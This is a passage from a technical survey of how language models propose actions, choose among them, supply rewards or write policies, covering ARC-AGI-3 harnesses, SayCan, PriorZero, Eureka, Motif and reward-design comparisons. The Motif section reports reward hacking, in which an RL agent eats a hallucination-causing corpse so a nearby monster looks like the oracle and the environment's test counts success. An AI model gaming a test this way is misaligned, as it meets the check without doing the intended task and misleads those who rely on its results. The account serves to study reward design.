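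This also casts doubt on the diagnosis of the early failures. Some of the recurring errors in the 160 runs may have been ones that any player would make without access to its own earlier reasoning. The two models might have scored well above 1% with a better memory, though GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% suggests that memory alone would not have been enough for them to do very well.

### Writing down the rules of a game

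When GPT-6 Astra enters an unfamiliar game, it writes the game's mechanics as logical rules and invents a shorthand for tracking the situation. ARC Prize calls this a compact symbolic world model. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example that ARC Prize posted from a game called s5i5. The notes begin "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which records the level, the direction a hub is facing and the length of one moving part. Other notes list which control performs which operation. The model can use such notes to work out the effect of a sequence of moves before making any of them.

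Zeng and colleagues turned this habit into a procedure. In their harness, Schema, a model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and plans inside the program before it acts. If a prediction fails, the model revises the rules. On the public games, Schema scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had reached 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. These scores are somewhat generous, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, with a stronger model or more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. Even so, models from before September could evidently play these games well if the harness made them write down and test their hypotheses about the rules.

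An open model can do much the same on a single graphics card. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that ran for nine hours without internet access. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short batches of actions. It records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in separate files, which remain available when the prompt fills up. It scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC Prize competition. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.6% in the final results. He also reports that first place in the paper competition went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose agent keeps a complete history of what it saw and did and searches it with code.

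All of these systems fit the second meaning of "without a reward function", because none of them is trained with RL on the games it is tested on. Instead, they play in a way that resembles a small scientific investigation, and only text changes during play.

### Longer games

A game can also be hard because it is long. NetHack, a dungeon game, can last for tens of thousands of turns, and a careless early move may ruin everything that follows. *BALROG*, a benchmark from Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), tests language models on six games, from short BabyAI tasks to NetHack, and measures how far they get in each. When it came out, the best model averaged about 32%, and none got beyond 2% in NetHack. Several models did worse with pictures of the game than with text alone. Those models are two years old, so the figures show where the field started.

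Newer models have finished long games. OpenAI lists several that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten, including *Pokémon FireRed*, which it played from screen images alone. People have published walkthroughs of that game for two decades, so the model may have relied partly on memory. Its win in *Slay the Spire 2* is more informative because the game came out after the model's training data ends and the daily challenge it beat is randomised. These are single successes, so they don't show how often the model would win.

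GPT-5.6 Sol was finishing *Pokémon* while its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. This contrast led OpenAI to suspect the harness, and the later scores partly support that suspicion. Familiarity probably played a role too, since a person who has read about a game for years will also do better at it than at an unnamed game with no stated rules.

### The level number and the training behind the models

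Sceptics can object that ARC-AGI-3 contains a reward. A rise in the level number indicates to the model that it has done the right thing, just as the +1 indicates to an RL agent that it has reached the green square. Somebody also had to write the code that checks whether a level is complete. ARC Prize itself describes the games as having "sparse rewards".

This is correct, so the games don't show an agent succeeding without any information about success. But they provide very little of it. A game in which OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.6 Sol has six levels, so it can report success at most six times. On the first level, the model has to guess the goal and reach it before the number has changed even once. An RL agent would need to encounter such a signal many times before its policy improved much, whereas the language model uses it once, to confirm or reject a guess. The objection therefore refutes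 the claim that a model needs no sign of success at all, but it doesn't show that anyone had to write a reward for the model to maximise.

It has more force outside games. A warehouse has no level number to show an agent that the manager is satisfied, so an agent that has misunderstood its instruction may carry on for weeks without finding out. Marcus, who was impressed by GPT-6 Astra's symbolic models, says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance where results can be verified. ARC-AGI-3 scores can't settle the question, because every game in the benchmark verifies the result.

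The other objection is that the models were themselves trained with RL, which OpenAI has used at large scale on its reasoning models since o1 in 2024. OpenAI says that it trains its models to reason privately before they act, with the reasoning kept in the conversation and long conversations summarised. The provider adapter recreates the same conditions, so part of the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% may come from letting the model work in the way it was rewarded for during training. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, but one of the submissions he selected for ARC-AGI-3 switched after six hours to weights trained with RL.

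Keeping the games secret doesn't remove this problem, because a developer could write hundreds of similar puzzle games, each with its own test for success, and train a model on them with RL. There is no public evidence of how much of this the companies have done. If they have done a lot, then in a sense people did write reward functions for ARC-AGI-3, but earlier and for other games.

This hardly matters to someone who wants to use a model, as long as the skill carries over to their task, because they still don't have to write a reward or train anything. It matters a great deal to the view's explanation that pretraining and instruction tuning are enough. Running the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model like GPT-6 Astra through the provider adapter would test that explanation. The closest thing to such a test is still the 2023 work with the small Flan-T5, which did poorly until Carta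 and colleagues trained it with a reward.

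## The view that models should propose actions and a value estimate should choose

A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is a sensible answer but useless to a robot that doesn't have one. Supporters of the proposal view therefore have the language model propose actions and use a value estimate learned in the actual environment to choose among them. This is a more modest claim than that an instruction is enough, because the instruction still states the task but the value estimate that ranks the options at run time is trained on a reward.

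### SayCan

The best-known early version is SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. They built it for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a stock of short skills, such as "find a sponge", each with a description in words. For an instruction *i* and a state *s*, SayCan gives every skill π, with description ℓ, the score

$$\text{score}(\pi) = p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; \times\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

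The first factor is the probability the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step. The second is an estimate of the chance that the robot will complete the skill from its current state. Multiplying them makes sense if a failed skill brings no progress and a completed one brings progress with probability equal to the first factor.

Suppose someone tells the robot about a spilled drink, and no sponge is in view. With made-up numbers, the scores might be:

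| Skill | Language model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model's top choice comes last because the robot can't pick up a sponge it hasn't found. Going to the table is the easiest skill, but it also scores lower than "find a sponge" because it does little about the spill. SayCan carries out "find a sponge", adds it to the prompt and scores all the skills again. With a sponge in front of the robot, the estimate for picking it up might rise to 0.8, and that skill would probably score highest. The loop ends when "done" gets the highest score.

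The success estimates came from RL. In training, an episode earned a reward of 1 if the robot carried out the command and 0 if it didn't. Three people watched a video of each attempt, and at least two had to agree that it had succeeded. With this reward and no discounting, the expected return is the probability of success, so a skill that works seven times out of ten has a value of 0.7. People had to judge attempts at the individual skills used to clean up a spill, but nobody had to define a reward for the whole task.

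Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them, compared with 67% when it used only the language model's probabilities. The difference was largest for the 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, where the rates were 64% and 18%. This is good evidence that the success estimate supplied something the language model lacked.

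But the success estimate could not correct every kind of mistake. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model, which often ended long tasks too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. The success estimate can't prevent this because it predicts only whether the robot can perform a skill, not whether the request has been met.

### PriorZero and search

A value estimate for the whole task could catch such mistakes. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) learns one from play and combines it with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The system also has a world model, a network that learns to predict where an action leads, what reward it brings and how much reward will follow.

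Before each move, PriorZero uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore a tree of imagined futures inside the world model. At each branching point, the search tries the action with the highest total of a value and a bonus. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value the search has found for the action so far, *N(s)* is the number of visits to the state, *N(s,a)* is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and *c* is a constant. *P* is the prior, an initial guess at how promising the action is. The search tries actions with high priors early, but an action's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, so the choice depends increasingly on *Q*. PriorZero then usually plays the action the search tried most often.

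The language model enters only through the prior at the root of the tree, which is the agent's real situation:

$$P_{\text{root}}(a) = 0.5\,\pi_{\text{WM}}(a) + 0.5\,\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a)$$

The first policy comes from the world model and the second from the language model. In one text game, the agent kept walking north into a closet and coming back. The world model still gave north a higher probability than west, while the language model gave most of its probability to west, which led to the hallway. If the world model gives north 0.7 and west 0.1, and the language model gives north 0.1 and west 0.8, averaging the two gives 0.40 for north and 0.45 for west. The search then tries west early and can test whether it leads to more reward.

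Several features of the design limit the harm from bad advice. The language model has no influence deeper in the tree, where situations exist only as numbers inside the world model, with no text to read. It also can't rule out any legal action, because each one keeps at least half the probability the world model gave it. Xiong and colleagues also prompt the language model to describe the situation neutrally before it rates any action, so that its reasoning doesn't merely justify a choice it has already made.

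They also retrain the language model as the agent plays. In the text games, they make 200 PPO updates to the language model after every 2,000 updates to the world model. These PPO updates make an action more likely if it turned out better than the value estimate had predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse.

UniZero is PriorZero without the language model. On four text games, PriorZero reached high scores much earlier than UniZero in two, finished higher in *Zork I*, and overtook UniZero in *Detective* after trailing at first. On 18 BabyAI levels, PriorZero's average return was 0.82 and UniZero's was 0.79.

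One level, SynthLoc, accounts for more than the whole difference between the methods' averages. PriorZero got 0.96 there and UniZero learned nothing useful, which adds 0.05 to PriorZero's average over 18 levels. UniZero therefore probably did slightly better on the other 17 levels taken together. The language model seems to have helped a lot where RL was stuck and very little elsewhere.

Xiong and colleagues also tried leaving the small language model's weights fixed. Its advice helped early in training, but the scores then levelled off below those of the full system, even in *Detective*, one of the easier games. When they removed the search, the agent failed in both games they tested. PriorZero learns from each environment's own reward throughout, so its results show what a language model can add to RL, but not that an agent can do without a reward.

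### Deciding when to ask the model

If a language model's advice helps most at the start, an agent could save money by asking for it less often later. *Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) uses an algorithm to decide when to ask. The paper studies contextual bandits, in which a learner sees a situation, picks one action and observes the loss. In its largest experiment, each situation is an Amazon product description, and the learner picks one of 13,330 tags.

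In each round, a selection algorithm hands the choice to one of two policies. One is the smallest version of Flan-T5, whose weights stay fixed, and the other is a standard bandit algorithm that learns from every round, whichever policy made the choice. The selection algorithm picks policy *j* with probability *p_j* and then estimates that policy's loss as

$$\hat{\ell}_j = \frac{\ell}{p_j}$$

and the other policy's loss as 0. The division makes up for uneven use. A policy that gets only one round in ten has each of its losses counted tenfold, so its estimated loss is right on average. The algorithm then shifts probability towards the policy with the lower estimated losses, while always leaving the bandit algorithm at least a fifth of the rounds.

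The combination earned an average reward of 0.336, more than six times what either policy earned alone (below 0.055). It called the language model in about 17,800 of 1.19 million rounds, or 1.5%. The reward used for selection was 1 for a correct tag and 0 for a wrong one, based on labels in the dataset. The system could learn when to use the language model only because every round had a labeled correct answer.

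Two policies that each score about 5% alone can reach 34% together, probably because the language model's early guesses supplied the first successes to learn from. With 13,330 tags, an untrained policy almost never picks a correct one by chance. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on a second dataset with 311 possible answers. The bandit algorithm scored 0.175 after learning as part of the combination and 0.118 after learning alone. When it learned only from the language model's choices, it scored 0.067, so those choices could not replace its own exploration.

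However, sequential decisions are hard because each action affects the situations that follow, and a contextual bandit leaves this out. An agent that walks away from the key has to walk back, but a wrong tag doesn't change which product comes next. The result is good evidence that a language model can give a learning algorithm a head start, but it doesn't show that the same selection rule would work over long episodes.

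### How often the proposals include a good action

A value estimate that ranks only a shortlist can't choose an action that the language model left out. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) measured how often the shortlist included a correct action in simulated household tasks. They sampled actions from a small vision-language model that they had fine-tuned on demonstrations, and used OpenAI's o3 to judge whether any were correct. At least one was correct 68% of the time with two samples, 79% with four and 89% with ten.

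These figures rise more slowly than they would if every sample had the same independent chance of being right. Under that assumption, if two samples include a correct action 68% of the time, ten would include one 99.7% of the time. The actual figure for ten is 89%, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in certain situations, where the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call such cases blind spots. If a model proposes a useful action with probability α, the chance that *k* independent samples all miss it is

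$$(1-\alpha)^k$$

With α = 0.2, eight samples miss it 17% of the time. If α is 0, more samples won't help, however good the chooser is.

Another way to measure proposals is to compare them with an expert's moves. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) did this for the cooperative card game Hanabi, using small, older language models on 4,400 test cases. The expert's move was the model's first choice in about 54% of cases and among its top five in more than 90%.

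Agreement with an expert can understate the quality of a model's proposals. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B matched the expert on only 22% of its steps in ALFWorld but completed 54.5% of the games. The expert searches the house in a fixed order, and a different order may work just as well. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) avoids this problem by accepting any action that is optimal according to a planner. By that standard, the model's preferred action was correct at 76.7% of the points tested in its reasoning.

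A shortlist of proposed actions can greatly reduce the computation needed for search. *Zork I* offers more than 50 actions at a step, so looking three steps ahead means considering at least 125,000 sequences. With five proposals per step, there are 125. But if each shortlist includes the best action 90% of the time, independently of the others, the search will miss the best three-step plan about 27% of the time.

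Longer lists of proposed actions don't always help. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), considering eight actions per step instead of one raised first-attempt success by 5.3 percentage points in ALFWorld and 3.4 in ScienceWorld, a text world of science tasks. Sixteen did no better than eight on the first attempt. PriorZero's mixture avoids missing actions by keeping every legal one, but its search then has to choose among all of them.

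### Whether the chooser can do without a reward

The chooser also has to recognise a good proposal. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by choosing among whole fixes instead of single actions. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0%. The researchers' selection method reached 76.4% without access to the hidden tests, recovering about four fifths of the possible gain.

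That method used judgements from language models, which raises the question of whether a value function trained on rewards is necessary. When Singhi and colleagues used an untrained copy of their small model to judge the model's proposals, the success rate was 64%, compared with 65% without a judge. The rate rose to 71% after they trained the judge on successful demonstrations and on flawed versions that o3 had written, with a verdict from o3 on each action.

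Their judge is a learned substitute for a reward, trained on verdicts without RL. But the demonstrations for these tasks still depended indirectly on a reward, because they came from an agent that other researchers had trained with RL.

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a language model to propose actions, predict the next observation and reward, and estimate the return after that. The agent takes the action with the highest total of predicted reward and estimated return. A false belief about the environment can therefore affect both the proposals and their scores. This design weakens the original advantage of a separate chooser, which was that it had learned from the actual environment. *Bayesian Language Decision* (2026) also does without a separate value function and scores candidate actions with ratios of the model's own action probabilities.

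A stronger language model can also choose among the proposed actions. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight actions and another picked one, with no extra training for either. Success rose from 47.5% to 55.2% when Qwen3.6-35B proposed the actions and from 73.3% to 77.9% when K2-Horizon-375B did, using whichever number of proposals worked better for each.

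Bhandari and colleagues also give a condition under which such a chooser is sure not to make the agent worse. The advantage of an action is the return expected after taking it, minus the return expected from the state as a whole, if the proposing policy π makes all later choices:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The combined agent does at least as well as the proposer alone if the chosen actions have an advantage of at least 0, averaged over the states it visits. The chooser therefore only has to pick actions that are good enough on average, without needing to calculate a value or have access to a reward. A reward still defines "good enough", and in Terminal-Bench that reward comes from the tests that check the finished task.

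The practical case for this arrangement is weak. Both choosing models scored above 80% on the benchmark when they acted alone, which is better than any of the pairs. The pairs also produced 3.6 to 8.7 times as much text as the proposer working alone. Someone with access to the stronger model would usually do better to let it act alone.

In some tasks, models may lack knowledge of their actions' consequences rather than a reward. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for listed options instead of writing text, on FrozenLake. Jev almost always moved towards the goal, even when the slippery ice made it safer to move away from a hole. Stating the right strategy in the prompt didn't fix this, but listing the squares where each move could end largely did. That information came from the game's exact rules, however, and in most real tasks an agent would have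 to learn it from experience.

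## The view that models should supply the reward and leave acting to reinforcement learning

Some researchers want language models to evaluate situations instead of acting in them, because a model that can't predict where its moves on slippery ice will take it may still rate the goal above a hole. The model's ratings would replace a hand-written reward, and an RL agent would learn by trial and error how to reach situations the model rates highly.

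The argument is partly that judging is easier than acting. Someone who has never driven can still tell a car on the road from a car in a ditch. Language models also learn from text, which often mentions that keys open doors but rarely lists the motor commands that bring a robot's gripper to a drawer handle. RL can learn those commands from experience if it gets some reward along the way. Klissarov and colleagues point out that RL can distil the language model's knowledge into a small network that reacts much faster, which matters for a robot that needs 50 commands per second.

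### Four ways to get a reward from a language model

The most obvious way to get a reward from a language model is to describe a situation and ask the model to rate progress from 0 to 5. The agent then receives the rating as its reward. This only works well if the model uses the scale consistently over thousands of separate calls.

The model can also write reward code, a program that calculates the reward from variables such as the distance between a gripper and a handle. The program takes little compute to run at every step and a person can read it, but the environment must provide suitable variables.

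A third source of reward is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a sentence or an image, so that similar contents get similar lists. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the observation, *e(o)*, and that of a sentence describing the goal, *e(g)*:

$$r(o) = \frac{e(o)\cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(o)\rVert\,\lVert e(g)\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. But "the door is open" and "the door is not open" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be too similar to make a useful reward.

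AI feedback instead has the model choose between two observations or answer "none". The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns these choices into scores, can also be written in terms of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(o_1)-r(o_2))}}$$

Suppose a door opens on one screen, the player bumps into a wall on another, and the judge prefers the first. The untrained reward model scores the door 0.2 and the wall 0.5, so the formula gives the judge's choice a probability of 43%. Training minimises −log *P*, and each correction is proportional to 1 − *P*, here 0.57. If the step size is 1, the door's score rises by 0.57 to 0.77 and the wall's falls by the same amount to −0.07. The predicted probability of the judge's choice is now 70%, so the next correction would be smaller. An answer of "none" pulls the two scores together, because its loss is lowest when *P*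 is 50%.

In practice, a neural network produces the scores, so one comparison also changes the scores of similar observations. The network can therefore score observations that the judge never compared.

### Eureka and reward code

Ma and colleagues set the pattern for reward code. Their method, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, tested on 29 simulated robot tasks, searches for the reward *R* that produces the best policy:

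$$\max_{R}\; F\big(\mathcal{A}(R)\big)$$

Here 𝒜(*R*) is the policy that RL produces by training on *R*, and *F* is a fitness function that scores the policy. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate rewards. RL trains a policy on each one. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate, with a record of how each term in that reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search has five rounds, or 80 candidates, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

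The record helps because a policy's final score doesn't show why a reward failed. If the record shows that one term stayed flat throughout training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. Without the record, the average normalised score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. A few of the successful rewards were negatively correlated with the experts' versions. Eureka also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then to turn it through a sequence of them. A policy trained on spinning from the start could not complete a single cycle.

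However, Eureka needs someone to supply *F*. In 20 of the 29 tasks, *F* was a hand-written test that returned 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eureka turned these tests into rewards an agent could learn from, but a person still had to write the tests. For cases without such a test, Ma and colleagues had a person describe in words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running. A large majority of 20 viewers preferred the resulting gait, although it was slightly slower.

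### Motif and exploration

NetHack displays a short message, such as a report that a door has opened, on 10% to 20% of its screens. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compare pairs of these messages, and fitted a reward model to its preferences. They then trained an RL agent on this reward. The language model never chose an action or received a list of possible actions.

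An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The agent trained on the score rushed down the dungeon and met monsters it was too weak to fight, while the agent trained on the model's reward killed more monsters and lived longer. The model's reward was also high for messages about opening doors. Opening a door earns no points by itself but usually leads somewhere new, so the reward encourages exploration before the agent has found anything valuable.

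A reward for good situations can bring back the problem of the agent that keeps picking up the same key. The guarantee that Ng, Harada and Russell proved covers rewards for a change in potential, but this agent gets a reward whenever a good message appears, including the tenth time. The researchers therefore divided the reward by a power of *N*, the number of times the message has appeared in the episode:

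$$r(o) \propto \frac{r_{\text{AI}}(o)}{N(o)^{3}}$$

The reward for the second appearance is an eighth of the reward for the first, and the reward for the third is a twenty-seventh. Even with endless repetition, the total is only about 1.2 times the first reward, so the agent does better by looking for something new.

Their hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With the model's reward added to the environment's reward for finding the oracle, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But the agent hardly ever left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold, eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations, and wait until a nearby monster looked like the oracle. This counted as success under the environment's test. When the researchers reworded the judge's prompt without changing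 its meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon as intended.

Deliberate changes to the prompt had more predictable effects. Asking the judge to prefer agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold, and asking for combat led to 150% more kills. A user can steer the agent in ordinary words, though the oracle result shows that small differences in wording may matter.

*Motif* still relied partly on the hand-written score. The messages came from games played by agents trained to maximise that score, and the standard prompt instructed the judge to prefer a high score. A prompt with no information about the game also gave good results, though not as good as the standard prompt's.

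### Judging against acting in four environments

In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues compared the two uses of a language model directly. They chose four environments with very different actions:

- MiniWob-Hard, five difficult tasks on simple web pages, such as ticking boxes and playing tic-tac-toe
- Wordle, the word-guessing game, with 200 possible words
- NetHack
- MetaWorld, in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, plays soccer and sweeps an object into a hole

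GPT-4o chose the actions, using a prompt that contained examples of good play and instructions to reason step by step and to criticise and revise its own choices. Smaller open models supplied the rewards, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images, and an RL agent trained on those rewards alone. Every result was an average over 10 runs with different random seeds.

AI feedback was the only one of the four kinds of reward that worked in every environment. Direct scores did nearly as well on MiniWob-Hard but fell far behind in NetHack, and embeddings did worst overall. Reward code could match AI feedback in MetaWorld, but only with a strong model and extra help:

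| Reward in MetaWorld | Extra help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o, from images | None | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o, from images | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code by GPT-4o, from the robot's state | None | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o, from the robot's state | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B, from the robot's state | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% |
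| AI feedback from PaliGemma, from images | None | 72% |

This doesn't contradict Eureka's results, because Eureka had the environment's source code and a fitness function to select the best of many candidates.

GPT-4o matched reinforcement learning from AI feedback in only one environment, MiniWob-Hard, where an action is something like "click this button". It did much worse in the other three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro acted about as well as GPT-4o, so the choice of model doesn't explain the gap. Adding the AI-feedback reward to GPT-4o's prompt didn't help much either, since the reward rates a situation but doesn't show how to reach a better one.

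The comparison was unequal because the RL agent practised in each environment and GPT-4o did not, so Klissarov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to act, using the same number of environment samples. With 256,000 samples, the RL agent trained on AI feedback succeeded 48% of the time, and the language model trained to imitate expert play succeeded 13% of the time. With a million samples, imitation reached 87% and AI feedback 72%, but imitation needed a large set of expert demonstrations and about 350 times as much computation. A language model that learned to act by RL alone reached only 9%. Training can therefore make a language model good at acting, but in 2024 it took a lot of data and computation.

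### What the models knew about their actions

Klissarov and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o acted badly because it didn't know what its actions would do. To test this, they gave models the current observation and an action, and asked which of two observations came next, the real one or a random one. They also showed models two successive observations and asked which of two actions connected them. Guessing would be right half the time on either question, and the models did relatively poorly on both.

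Predicting the next observation without options to choose from was even harder, with accuracy of 65% on MiniWob-Hard, 28% in Wordle and 0% in NetHack. MiniWob-Hard is the easiest of these to predict because the whole page is visible and a click always has the same effect.

The models plausibly did badly in NetHack and MetaWorld because they knew too little about what their actions would do, but Klissarov and colleagues say that something else must also have gone wrong in Wordle. The test measured only what the models knew in advance. An agent that keeps notes could start out knowing just as little and learn what its actions do by trying them.

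### Why the rewards worked, and how to repair them

A good reward gives an agent credit early. To test whether AI feedback does this, Klissarov and colleagues wrote a nearly perfect Wordle player and calculated its expected return from each position. The reward from this feedback correlated almost perfectly with these values. In NetHack and MetaWorld, the reward agreed more closely with the value estimates of well-trained agents than with those of beginners. The language model had in effect supplied a rough version of the value estimates that RL would otherwise have had to learn, so the agent got useful feedback before the end of an episode.

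Agents trained on AI feedback did about as well as agents trained on human-designed rewards, with average scores of 89.9 and 86.3 respectively across the four environments. But the MetaWorld results came after fine-tuning the judge, so they aren't evidence that models can replace human reward designers without adaptation.

When an RL agent learned to sweep an object into a hole using PaliGemma's original feedback, it succeeded only 15% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues then fine-tuned PaliGemma on only about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o, and the agent's success rate rose substantially. PaliGemma lost little of its ability on general tests of image understanding. When they instead trained it to choose the robot's actions, any large improvement came with the loss of nearly all its other abilities.

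When Klissarov and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the language model judge's preferences became almost useless. Adding a few sentences of hints about the new rules to the prompt restored their close match with good play.

### Two ways the reward failed

*Motif* discouraged repetition with a formula that counts how often each observation has occurred. Counting is easy with short text messages but hard with camera images, which are almost never identical. Klissarov and colleagues tried to replace the count by showing the judge pairs of sequences instead of single observations and telling it to avoid repetitive sequences. In NetHack, this worked about as well as counting, but only under two conditions.

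First, the judge had to keep supplying preferences during training. Performance collapsed when all the preferences came from a dataset collected in advance. As an agent learns, it reaches situations and behaves in ways that the old data doesn't cover, and the reward model's scores for these may be little better than guesses.

The reward model also had to take history into account. A version given only the current observation did equally badly, because it could not tell opening a new door from repeatedly opening and closing the same one. Preferences collected in advance were good enough for *Motif* because the count handled repetition. A prompt can replace the count, but the judge must then keep supplying preferences throughout training, which adds to the cost.

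### Reward design on equal terms in 2026

Eureka has had many successors, and new methods such as *MLREF* (2026) are still compared against it. The most informative comparison is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), in which researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh ran six published methods with equal training budgets on four sets of simulated robot tasks. REvolve, which keeps several populations of reward programs and combines them, did best on three of the four sets. The differences among most of the other methods were too small to rank them clearly.

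In one Eureka run, the model wrote eight valid reward functions from the same prompt for pressing a button. The best led to a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst led to one that never succeeded. The selection step matters because a user who asked for only one reward could have received the worst.

The method of selection therefore matters. Eureka and REvolve, as tested, used the benchmark's hand-written score. RDA instead uses a vision-language model to rate images of the trained policy at work, without access to that score. It comes closer to doing without a hand-written reward, but its results were less consistent on humanoid and assistive robot tasks.

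The researchers then improved RDA with five simple changes, such as giving the judge numerical readings as well as images. The new method, ERA-U, ranked second overall across 21 tasks, behind ERA-S, which is identical except that it selects rewards with the benchmark's own reference reward. Removing the hand-written score from the search therefore reduced performance relatively little. The researchers used benchmark scores from only four of the tasks to choose ERA-U's design, and the ranking held when they left those tasks out.

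A more serious limitation is that a model can't accurately reward behavior when the relevant details aren't visible. Two of the researchers watched videos of the policies and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark score for a robot arm at a table (0.78), but poorly for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). For example, a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing on a patient's arm. The researchers expect models to have the same difficulty. The assumption that models judge better than they act is therefore safer for tasks like opening a drawer than for assistive tasks like scratching a person's itch.

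### How well the 2024 result has aged

GPT-4o was a fair choice of actor in 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board*, it was the strongest model on the BALROG game benchmark at the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so the conclusion that they can't act needs to be checked against newer ones.

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, among them Klissarov, tested 14 later models, including GPT-5, on NetHack. The models' average progress was still only 0.69% when they chose individual commands, and 1.98% when they chose among 78 skills, short programs for things like exploring a level or fighting a monster. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 3% of games with individual commands and in 84% with skills. This fits the 2024 finding that models act well when each action is a meaningful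 step and badly when it is a single keystroke.

With better memory and tools, language models can make progress in NetHack by choosing their own commands. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a searchable log of the game, while the agents still sent ordinary game commands, in batches of up to 30. Their best single game reached 25.7% progress, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published game. Over five attempts at the same dungeon, with the log kept between attempts, the best reached 40.8%. These are best results, not averages, and the last one benefits from replaying a known dungeon.

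These results don't show that using a model to act now works better than using it to supply rewards. Klissarov and colleagues measured the game score in NetHack, while Fox and colleagues measured progress and did not include an RL agent trained on AI feedback. Models have also become better at supplying rewards, and in 2024 Llama 3.2-V already gave significantly better ones in MetaWorld than the older PaliGemma. A fair comparison would use a current model in both roles.

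The NetHack results also don't change the findings on Wordle and MetaWorld. The Wordle result is probably out of date, since current models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. This success also weakens the explanation that models act badly because they don't know what their actions do, as an agent with a good memory can learn this while it plays. The case for leaving the acting to RL remains most convincing in MetaWorld, because a robot arm needs frequent, precise commands and a large model is slow.

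Leaving acting to reinforcement learning requires a lot of training. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that each time Eureka revises a reward, RL has to update a policy thousands of times before it's clear whether the revision helped. A coding model that rewrites the robot's controller directly needs only one trial per revision, though it may not reach the same peak performance.

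## The view that the reward should stay and the training should go: models that write the policy as code

A coding model can improve a robot's controller without RL if it gets feedback on whether each new version is better than the last. Some researchers use the hand-written reward function for this feedback and replace the RL algorithm with a language model, which writes a program that chooses the actions. This program is the policy, and it runs without the language model once it is finished.

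The aim is the same as in RL, but the search is over programs *c* instead of the weights of a neural network:

$$\max_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad a_t = c(o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

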